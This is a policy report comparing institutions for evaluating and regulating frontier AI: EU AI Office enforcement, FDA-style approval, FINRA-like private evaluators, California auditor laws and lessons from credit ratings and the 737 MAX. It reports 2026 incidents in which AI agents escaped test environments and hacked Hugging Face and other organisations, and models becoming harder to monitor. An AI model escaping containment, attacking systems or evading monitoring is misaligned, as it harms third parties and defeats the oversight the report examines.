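The AI Office shares supervision of AI in Europe with other authorities. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it oversees general-purpose models, applications that a provider builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle other applications. If a company builds a tool for screening job applicants on someone else's model, the Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). So although the Office both evaluates and regulates models, it has to coordinate with these authorities when a fault in a model causes harm through an application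 they supervise.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, or it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. A stricter rule might leave few qualified candidates.

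Critics of combined bodies worry that a regulator will judge tests it designed itself. The Commission decides which model to examine, picks the testers, interprets the result and rules on whether the provider broke the law. Officials who have spent months on a test have an incentive to believe it worked. The rules on choosing experts do not bar a panel member from helping to raise an alert and then running the evaluation that follows.

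Providers can object to an expert, see the evidence against them, submit their own evidence, and challenge a fine in the EU's courts. These safeguards protect against false alarms, but they do little about a test that misses a real danger, because a provider that passes has no reason to complain. Someone else has to repeat the test to catch that error.

### The first four months

The Commission began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Commission used one set to ask developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training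 data.

Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that these requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about an application that the AI Office supervises. It risks a fine only if it answers and the answer is wrong or misleading. Article 91 has no such exception for requests about models. A model provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not.

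The Commission then turned to the summer's hacking incidents. In July, agents running on two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked three organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office considered the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

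On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked what the companies had changed since the incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

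Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Fines can deter a company from hiding an incident, but a company cannot report one it has not noticed, so someone also has to be able to monitor the agents.

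In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. After four months of enforcement, the Commission had thus sent both companies questions but had issued no orders or fines, and it had apparently not compelled a test of either company's models.

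That record is too short to show whether the powers work. Regulators normally start with questions, and the prospect of a fine may already have made the answers fuller. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wanted the Commission to use its powers early, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

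Enforcement also has political consequences. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The most important companies the AI Office oversees are American too. An evaluator that can fine them has to expect a trade dispute over its findings, which a body that only publishes research can more easily avoid.

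### Slow hiring and ageing rules

The team that supervises the most capable models is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 people in late July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* put it at 37. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gave a figure of about 35 of the AI Office's roughly 145 staff and reported that the work would probably need more than 150. In the same week, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 additional people were joining the Office, but the numbers are so close that these may be the same people. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

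Dagens PS blames rigid EU pay scales, which cannot compete with salaries in the AI industry. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap, but the Office's staff still have to specify the tests and recognise poor ones. The Office also relies heavily on providers' own declarations. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures on computing power and test results.

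With so few people, the Office has to set priorities. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in Dagens PS against devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. A larger budget would ease this disagreement, though much of it would go to salaries higher than EU pay rules currently allow.

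A law can also become outdated when the technology changes every few months. Arab48 reports Virkkunen's response that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle and that the scientific panel's advice will help the Commission keep up. The design of the rules partly supports her, since the Act requires providers to evaluate their models without prescribing particular tests, and a voluntary code of practice supplies more of the detail. Experts can revise a code faster than legislators can amend an act, but a company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did.

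In the summer's incidents, the harm occurred during testing, whereas much of EU product law applies when a company puts something on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts dispute this, and the companies could contest it in court.

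If the official is right, the AI Office's powers are weakest at the stage when a pre-deployment evaluation would be most useful. The Office could therefore have a stronger right to see a model than AISI has, but see it later than AISI does.

### Requiring permission before release

Under the AI Act, a provider can release a model unless the Commission steps in. Approval regulation keeps a product off the market until a regulator allows it. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a system in which a regulator makes a company run tests and then uses the data to decide whether the company may proceed. They note that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, called for an "FDA-like" regime for AI at a congressional hearing in 2023.

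In the United States, a company tests a new drug on animals and then, in stages, on people. Early human trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and later ones test safety and benefit in patients. The company submits the results to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the agency can demand more studies, change the label or remove the drug from sale.

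Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works because medicines meet several conditions, most of which frontier AI meets poorly:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A particular molecule | Developers and users can change a model after approval |
| Known companies | Registered sponsors run the trials | Few developers now, but cheaper training could add many |
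| Measurable risks | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Some harms have no reliable probability, or nobody has imagined them |
| Visible testing | The regulator sees the trials and their results | Developers share limited information, and tests can mislead |
| Visible development | Doctors and insurers make secret sales difficult | A developer could train a model secretly, though heavy computing use might reveal it |

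The first condition causes the most practical trouble. A company that gives a model new tools or further training may change what it can do, whereas a doctor who prescribes a pill does not alter the molecule. Requiring approval for every change would bring the regulator an enormous number of applications, but requiring it only for new models could let dangerous changes escape review. These changes also make evidence harder to pool. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but two users of one AI model may have very different systems.

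Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that tests can reveal dangers nobody has thought of. They compare red-teaming with the stress tests that banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator also has to check that companies do the tests, and even the FDA struggles with this. Companies promised to run 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no AI regulator has nearly that many staff.

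Under approval regulation, a slow regulator would also delay developers, whose models could no longer go on sale untested. The hypothetical centre that can test 24 models a year but receives 30 would leave six more waiting each year. After two years the queue would hold 12 models, or half a year's work, and a company joining the end would wait six months for testing to begin. Companies would press the regulator to approve faster, and large developers might survive a delay that ruined smaller competitors.

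The 2026 incidents strengthen the paper's warning that developing a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped agents from attacking Hugging Face during a test. In the United States, drug regulation also starts before release, since a company needs a special approved status before it may study a new drug in people. An AI regulator that faithfully copied the FDA would therefore also require permission for risky training runs and tests, so officials would have to judge a model before much evidence about it existed.

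Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. They expect better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation to overcome some of the difficulties. The EU could supply some of that experience, since the AI Office can learn which findings predict harm before any release depends on them.

### Britain's existing regulators

Since 2023, British governments have mostly left AI to existing regulators, each applying its own law in its own field, while AISI studies frontier models. Britain has no AI Office or licensing agency. Relying on existing regulators has advantages. A financial regulator, for example, already understands banks and can act at once against one that misuses AI.

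The approach works less well when a danger lies in the model itself. After the hacking incidents, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said it was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and was "monitoring developments closely". ITPro's *Reports*, an August 2026 article on the British response to rogue AI, cautions against reading this as a sign of a crackdown. The regulator had recently proposed a scheme that would temporarily exempt innovators from parts of data protection law.

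Its remit also fits the problem poorly. Data protection law plainly matters if an AI agent steals personal data, but it is of little use if a test shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A bank or medicines regulator has no obvious authority over that case either. AISI can identify the danger, but none of these regulators is responsible for stopping the model's release.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. A single regulator would be responsible for such cases and give developers one authority to deal with. It would also need expertise in everything from hiring software to cyber weapons, and would sometimes disagree with the regulators that already cover those fields. The EU gained new powers but did not create a single regulator, and left most applications to national authorities.

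Ministers have not committed to one approach. In August Narayan, the AI minister, said that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if regulation looked like a way to protect the public, and that it should not obsess over the mechanism. The measures ministers announced that autumn, such as the amendments on reporting AI incidents, did not include a single regulator.

If Parliament created a regulator with legal powers, it would have to decide what to do with AISI. Moving AISI into the regulator would let the same body evaluate models and act on the findings, but AISI might then have the same hiring problems as the AI Office, and developers might become more guarded. Parliament could instead leave AISI outside and require the regulator to respond publicly, by a deadline, whenever AISI reported a serious danger.

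## Private and industry-funded evaluators under public supervision

The AI Office struggles to hire because EU pay scales cannot match industry salaries. A government can avoid that problem by leaving the testing to private organisations and supervising them. It could rely on a single self-regulatory organisation, or license several private verifiers and let developers choose among them. In 2026 officials in Washington considered the first approach, while California legislated for independent verifiers.

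### The case for private evaluators

Testing frontier models takes well-paid researchers and a lot of computing power. Most of the money would probably have to come from industry, as Demis Hassabis argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would pay. If five developers each contributed $40 million a year, an evaluator could pay market salaries and would have $200 million, twenty times the reported allocation of the American government's testing centre.

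Private bodies may also adapt faster, since they can drop a test as soon as models outgrow it, without the procedures that slow a regulator. Michael Selig, who chairs the American regulator of futures markets, made a similar argument about finance in *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference* (Selig, 2026). He told an industry regulator and its members, who had an interest in agreeing, that modern markets are too complex and move too fast for government agencies to oversee alone.

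In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) expects AI to change supervision, for example by writing new tests automatically or monitoring developers continuously. Nobody knows yet which methods will work, so he wants several private organisations to try different ones. He also thinks a specialised private body would know more about what goes on inside a developer than a government agency would.

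The state would also have less testing to do. The hypothetical centre that must test 30 releases a year needs four teams. If private evaluators tested all 30, a single public team could repeat eight of the tests, chosen at random. If the private evaluators had wrongly passed three dangerous models, the chance that the public team would re-test at least one of them is about 62 per cent, and an evaluator that could lose its licence would take that risk seriously. On average, though, the public team would re-test fewer than one of the three. Spot checks can make a careless evaluator more careful, but most of its mistakes would still reach the market.

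### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, is the usual American example of an industry body under public supervision. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). FINRA writes rules, licenses the people who sell securities, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes.

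FINRA can investigate a member firm, decide whether it broke the rules, fine it and expel it. According to a Cato Institute commentary (2026), most brokers cannot practically do business without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion is close to a ban.

One limit on the industry's control is that public governors must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this rule is not enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest and the board's priorities can drift. The industry also remains prominent on the board, whose chairman, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial and a "firm believer" in self-regulation, according to FINRA (2026).

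The other limit is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. According to the Cato commentary, the SEC has gradually taken over more of the real decisions, while FINRA still does much of the daily work. A similar shift in AI would make a private evaluator somewhat slower, but the shift may be unavoidable because the government would have to deal with the evaluator's mistakes.

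Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel, argued in court that a private body could not exercise this kind of government power. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. A private AI body with the power to keep models off the American market would probably also need a public agency to review its bans.

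FINRA's funding model would be hard to copy for frontier AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so if one leaves in protest, the lost fees barely affect its budget. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five of them shared an evaluator's costs equally, each could remove a fifth of its budget by leaving, which would give each company leverage over the evaluator. Compulsory fees would remove this leverage, but a legislature has to impose them.

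### The Hassabis proposal

Hassabis proposed a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. It would design tests for cyber, biological and other serious dangers, and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on those that affect national security. It would also look for deception and attempts by AI agents to bypass their safeguards.

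The body would decide which models count as frontier by setting score thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and would update them as models improved. Any model above the thresholds would count, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Models below them would be exempt, which would spare start-ups and universities the cost of a review.

At first, developers would voluntarily share a model for review up to 30 days before its release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government would require frontier models to pass them before deployment in the United States. Developers would also work with the body on critical flaws that appeared after release. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

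The proposal begins much like AISI's voluntary testing and ends as approval regulation, with a private body holding the veto. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to make this change, or who would hear a developer's appeal. Both decisions have large commercial stakes. For example, a developer that doubted its next model would pass could argue indefinitely that the tests were not ready.

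The developers would also help write the early tests. This is sensible because they employ most of the people who know how, but a company that has seen a test can train its model to do well on it. Hassabis acknowledges this problem and wants the body eventually to build tests that developers never see. He also expects companies to want the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab", but once that label brings a compulsory test, a company might prefer its model to score just below the threshold.

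The body could be useful even before testing became compulsory. Ball notes that rival developers who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, and a go-between can help them avoid this. A coordinated slowdown would carry a much greater antitrust risk, so the body would probably need explicit legal protection to organise one.

### The White House proposal

Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted the body working before the end of the year and that his talks with the Trump administration had gone well. The administration was already developing something similar. Within days, Bloomberg reported on a plan for an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input and report to the SEC (carried by Claims Journal, 2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped write the plan,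 and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Technology executives had complained that the government's recent moves to slow certain releases were improvised.

The idea had influential supporters, including Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, as an August commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted. But President Trump had not reviewed the plan by 21 July, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The measures he announced that autumn did not create the new regulator.

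On 4 October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew whether the Force's leader would set safety standards or review advanced models, as MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reported. The administration had not adopted the FINRA plan, though it could still return to it.

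### Competing verifiers

Ball proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private organisations, rather than rely on a single industry body. These organisations would set standards for AI developers and check that developers meet them. The commission's members would include officials with expertise in AI and appointees of Congress and the president. It could license any number of organisations, investigate them and revoke their licences, but it would have no broad power to write rules.

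Joining the scheme would be voluntary, and each developer that joined would choose its own verifier. It would have to meet that verifier's published standards and undergo an audit every year. In return, it would gain a "safe harbour" from tort claims, which are lawsuits by people who have suffered harm. If a criminal used the developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer over that misuse unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

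The safe harbour covers harm that users cause with a model, but the company remains liable if its own model escapes from a secure environment and attacks someone. OpenAI would therefore have had no protection for the July attack on Hugging Face. Ball also describes weaker versions. For instance, lawmakers could cap the protection at $500 million of property damage, or replace it with a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise.

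Developers might all choose the most lenient verifier. To prevent this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every developer it certified loses the safe harbour. A careful company would then avoid a lax verifier, because another client's disaster could leave it without protection.

Whether this works depends on how often the commission revokes licences. Suppose the safe harbour is worth $200 million a year to a developer, which would lose a full year's protection if its verifier lost its licence. If a strict verifier costs $20 million a year more than a lenient one, it is worth the extra money only if the lenient one is at least 10 percentage points more likely to lose its licence that year. If the commission revokes licences once a decade, the lenient verifier is the better financial choice. The commission would also find it hardest to punish the most popular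 verifier, since revoking its licence could expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

Ball recognises that verifiers will need to hire people from the companies they audit, and that many of these people will own shares in those companies. He suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of the workforce they make up. Competition between verifiers creates a conflict of interest that these rules would not address, because an auditor with no shares in a developer still wants to keep it as a client.

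### California's laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. Senate Bill 813 originally resembled Ball's framework. Its sponsor was Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his paper.

In early 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm the models caused (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813*, 2025). By May, lawmakers had reduced the immunity to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813*, 2025). The January 2026 version centred on a state AI safety commission and "independent verification organizations".

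The enacted bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is only 1,669 words long. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. Verifiers must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The agency also convenes working groups to identify safety standards. A California Assembly analysis of a slightly earlier version defined two kinds of audit, one that checks whether a system complies with state law and one that assesses it against an advanced safety standard.

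The aims that McNerney's office lists do not include protection from lawsuits. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer, although a good report might reassure customers and insurers or help the company in court. The change also removes a serious objection to the original bill, which would have given companies immunity based on tests that nobody yet knew how to do well.

Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for them, according to Ramos's report on the signing. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as chapter 178 of that year's statutes. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version, which would have let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct, would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. That is roughly what the federal government spends on its whole model-testing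 centre, so even a register of private evaluators needs substantial public funding if somebody is to follow up the complaints.

### The external auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control, which the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) sets out:

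- Technical controls that monitor a model's dangerous abilities during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets faults fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls, monitoring and detection.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor.

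An external auditor under the accord would mainly check whether the company's safety systems work as intended, rather than measure everything a new model can do. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not name a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord therefore has no equivalent of the SEC or of Ball's commission, and a company could apparently choose and pay its own auditor.

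Breaking a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter point out that regulators or private parties might sue a signatory for deceptive practices, and that the SEC might act if a listed company misled investors about its controls. Customers could write the four layers into contracts, and courts could treat them as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that did not sign. Such cases would mostly arise after something went wrong or a broken promise came to light.

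### Credit ratings before 2008

Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators with the borrowers who paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but from the 1970s the main agencies charged bond issuers instead. In the 2000s, banks bundled home loans into new securities and needed top ratings to sell them, because many pension funds and other buyers could hold only highly rated investments.

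The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. The commission blamed faulty computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, the agencies' pursuit of market share, a shortage of staff and weak public oversight. A separate Senate subcommittee investigation found that issuers could also shop around for the agency with the most favourable view.

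A 2006 law gave the SEC authority over credit rating agencies but barred it from regulating how they arrived at their ratings. A supervisor in that position can check that an agency has a conflict-of-interest policy but can do little about a bad rating model. An AI supervisor would have the same difficulty if it could inspect an evaluator's paperwork but not repeat its tests.

The comparison with credit rating agencies fits competing verifiers better than it fits Hassabis's Standards Body. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, and a developer could do the same with licensed verifiers, but not with a single body. A single body would instead be vulnerable to joint pressure from the few large companies that supplied most of its money. The accord's auditors may be the closest match to rating agencies, since each company can apparently choose and pay its own.

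AI evaluation is also harder to police than credit rating because mistakes are harder to detect. Investors can eventually compare bond ratings with defaults across thousands of securities. An evaluator's mistake in clearing a dangerous model may go undetected unless someone misuses the model, and the first evidence could then be a catastrophe. Ball expects reputation to keep private verifiers honest, but that requires some record of which verifiers were right, and the rating agencies failed even though they had such a record.

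### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could block a dangerous model from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which calls the idea an "FAA for AI". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it has long delegated much of the work to manufacturers. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf.

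Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control program called MCAS received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. After the crashes, the FAA convened an international team of aviation authorities, which found that the certification documents had not kept up with the design and that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

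The House transport committee published its own investigation in September 2020. It found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, a delay that could have destroyed a real aircraft. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this result but did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported possible undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's experts.

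These findings weaken the argument that a state can easily supervise a few evaluators. The FAA had strong legal powers, decades of experience and only one delegate to supervise at Boeing, yet it still missed an important change to MCAS. To catch it, someone at the agency needed to understand the system well enough to ask the right question. A government that outsourced all AI testing would gradually lose the staff with that kind of understanding.

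An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary, however, concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective overall, and recommended improving delegation instead of ending it. Congress did roughly that in December 2020, passing a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

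The analogy does not extend to who employs the evaluators. Boeing paid the people who certified its aircraft and controlled their careers, whereas FINRA-style staff and licensed verifiers would work for somebody else. Boeing's representatives were more like the internal safety teams in the White House accord. They also had numerical limits on how often a dangerous failure might occur, a clearer standard than any available to AI auditors. The FAA could ground the aircraft once it recognised the danger, but under the accord nobody could order a model withdrawn from use.

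### Separating standards, infrastructure and testing

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could work if its founders settle several problems at the outset, including the conflict of interest.

FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but an AI evaluator would soon hold such information, for instance a working method of attacking a power grid. Its early access to every leading developer's models would also attract foreign spies. If intelligence agencies took control of the evaluator to protect it, it could become a branch of the security services without their usual safeguards, but without their involvement the country might first learn of a dangerous AI ability from an adversary. Under one proposal, a small group of cleared officials would tell evaluators about real threats but would not write the tests. The evaluator would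 publish general ratings, give detailed findings to the developer and classify the most dangerous details.

Foreign governments and the public would also need reasons to trust the results. Officials in Brussels or Seoul are unlikely to accept an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards. Many citizens care more about jobs, privacy and inequality than about the dangers that worry developers and security agencies. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect funding for tests of effects on people's rights. A broader remit might win more support, but it would give the body more to argue about and less time to evaluate the most dangerous models.

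Even a trusted evaluator depends on access, which developers currently grant one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. One proposal would therefore require companies to commit funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The access would include systems used only internally.

The science of evaluation is also immature. Tests become too easy, published scores often omit their margin of error, and findings soon go out of date. Under one proposal, evaluators would certify how a company monitors its models over time and say openly that early results are provisional. This approach handles frequent model updates better, but an evaluator that checks only procedures could approve a well-run company with a dangerous model, so evaluators would still have to test the models themselves.

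The proposal's main remedy is to separate three jobs that an industry body would otherwise combine. The people who write the standards for what counts as "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing software and equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that could make them available to every evaluator. Institutions with a record of public service would do the testing. One suggested pairing is RAND, a research organisation that can handle classified work, and a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

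This would make it harder for a company to buy an easy standard, one of the main dangers of the rating agencies' business. It would also create more work, because a tester who finds that a standard misses something important would have to persuade a separate organisation to change it, possibly while the developer waits to release a model. Nguyen and colleagues say little about who would act on a bad result, so their plan would need either backing from a regulator or something like Hassabis's compulsory stage.

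Private evaluation under public supervision would also need someone other than the AI companies to pay for the standards. Congress is the obvious candidate. It could fund the government's own testing centre to write them, but the centre's present budget would cover little of the work.

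## Which safety functions suit which institution

A government does not have to adopt any of the three designs whole. It could leave testing to a body like AISI, give fines to a regulator and license private firms for routine checks. Five questions help to decide which body suits a function:

- How fast does the necessary knowledge change?
- Does the function need coercion?
- Does the decision weigh one public value against another, such as safety against access to a useful product?
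- How much secrecy does it need?
- Would the same people do it better if they also did something else?

Safety functions that depend on fast-changing knowledge are better suited to a small specialist body, which can hire quickly and drop old methods. A public authority that answers to voters and courts is better suited to functions that involve coercion or conflicts of value. If a function requires secrecy, that is a reason to involve few organisations.

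*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions for international bodies and groups those that support each other into four model institutions. A research project, for example, would be separate from an organisation that sets standards, helps countries apply them and possibly monitors compliance. The paper accepts that the functions "could be split in multiple ways".

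### Testing and advice

Methods for testing frontier models go out of date within months, and a team can develop them without compelling anyone. Both facts favour giving this work to an evaluation body. Araujo and colleagues think that existing agencies can handle AI's effects in their own sectors, but that advanced models need a dedicated body because they change so quickly. The people who design tests should also run some of them, since they will be the first to notice when a task has become too easy.

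How much secrecy an evaluation requires affects whether a public body or a private firm should do it. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon draws on classified knowledge, and the result may itself be dangerous, so few organisations should hold either. Testing whether a model refuses ordinary harmful requests is much less sensitive, and several private firms could do it.

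A regulator that leaves testing to others still needs people who can repeat a test, as the FAA's experience with Boeing showed.

A body that tests AI models is well suited to advise government, because the people who ran a test can best explain its results. A private verifier could explain them equally well, but it would be advising ministers on whether to restrict its own clients.

### Standards

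Setting standards involves both specifying how to run a test, including the tools and the number of attempts, and deciding how much danger is too much. Araujo and colleagues draw a related distinction between developing standard procedures, as the American and Japanese institutes did, and setting standards that feed into regulation, as in the EU. An evaluation body can develop procedures, but limits on danger suit a regulator or a legislature because they need legal force and setting them requires weighing competing values.

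Researchers disagree about whether one body should both set standards and test against them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is a precedent for combining the two. It crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to an Associated Press report carried by El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. An agency that tests what it regulates knows what it can measure, but it may be slow to admit that its own test has stopped working, which matters more for AI models than for cars. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore separate the people who write standards from the people who test, whereas Ho and colleagues group standards with compliance monitoring.

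The two jobs are also hard to separate in practice. Suppose a regulator bans any model that can complete a certain cyberattack unaided, and leaves the details of the test to an evaluation body. A test with ten attempts has an 18 per cent chance of catching a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time. With a hundred attempts, the chance is 87 per cent. The number of attempts therefore largely determines which models the ban covers, even though it looks like a technical detail. The evaluation body should propose the number and explain what the test could miss, and the regulator should approve the number.

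### Information, fines and the veto

Demanding information from companies and imposing fines both suit a general-purpose regulator, because they require coercive powers and the skills involved, such as running a fair hearing, change slowly. The same body should do both, since the threat of a fine gives a company a reason to answer requests for information.

The power to veto a release is harder to assign. The evidence changes quickly, which is a reason to leave the decision with the testers. But a veto can deprive people of a useful product and cost a company a great deal of money, so there is also a case for giving the decision to someone voters and courts can hold responsible.

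If nobody can veto a model's release, the developer decides, but every candidate for holding that veto has a weakness. A regulator may be too cautious, because people will blame it for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product. A minister may give in to a company that matters to the economy. An industry body may protect its members or obstruct their competitors.

If AI law gives a government no veto over model releases, it may still use other powers to hold back a model, and developers may then face a veto without suitable procedures. The Trump administration used export controls to slow Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe to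 release at home.

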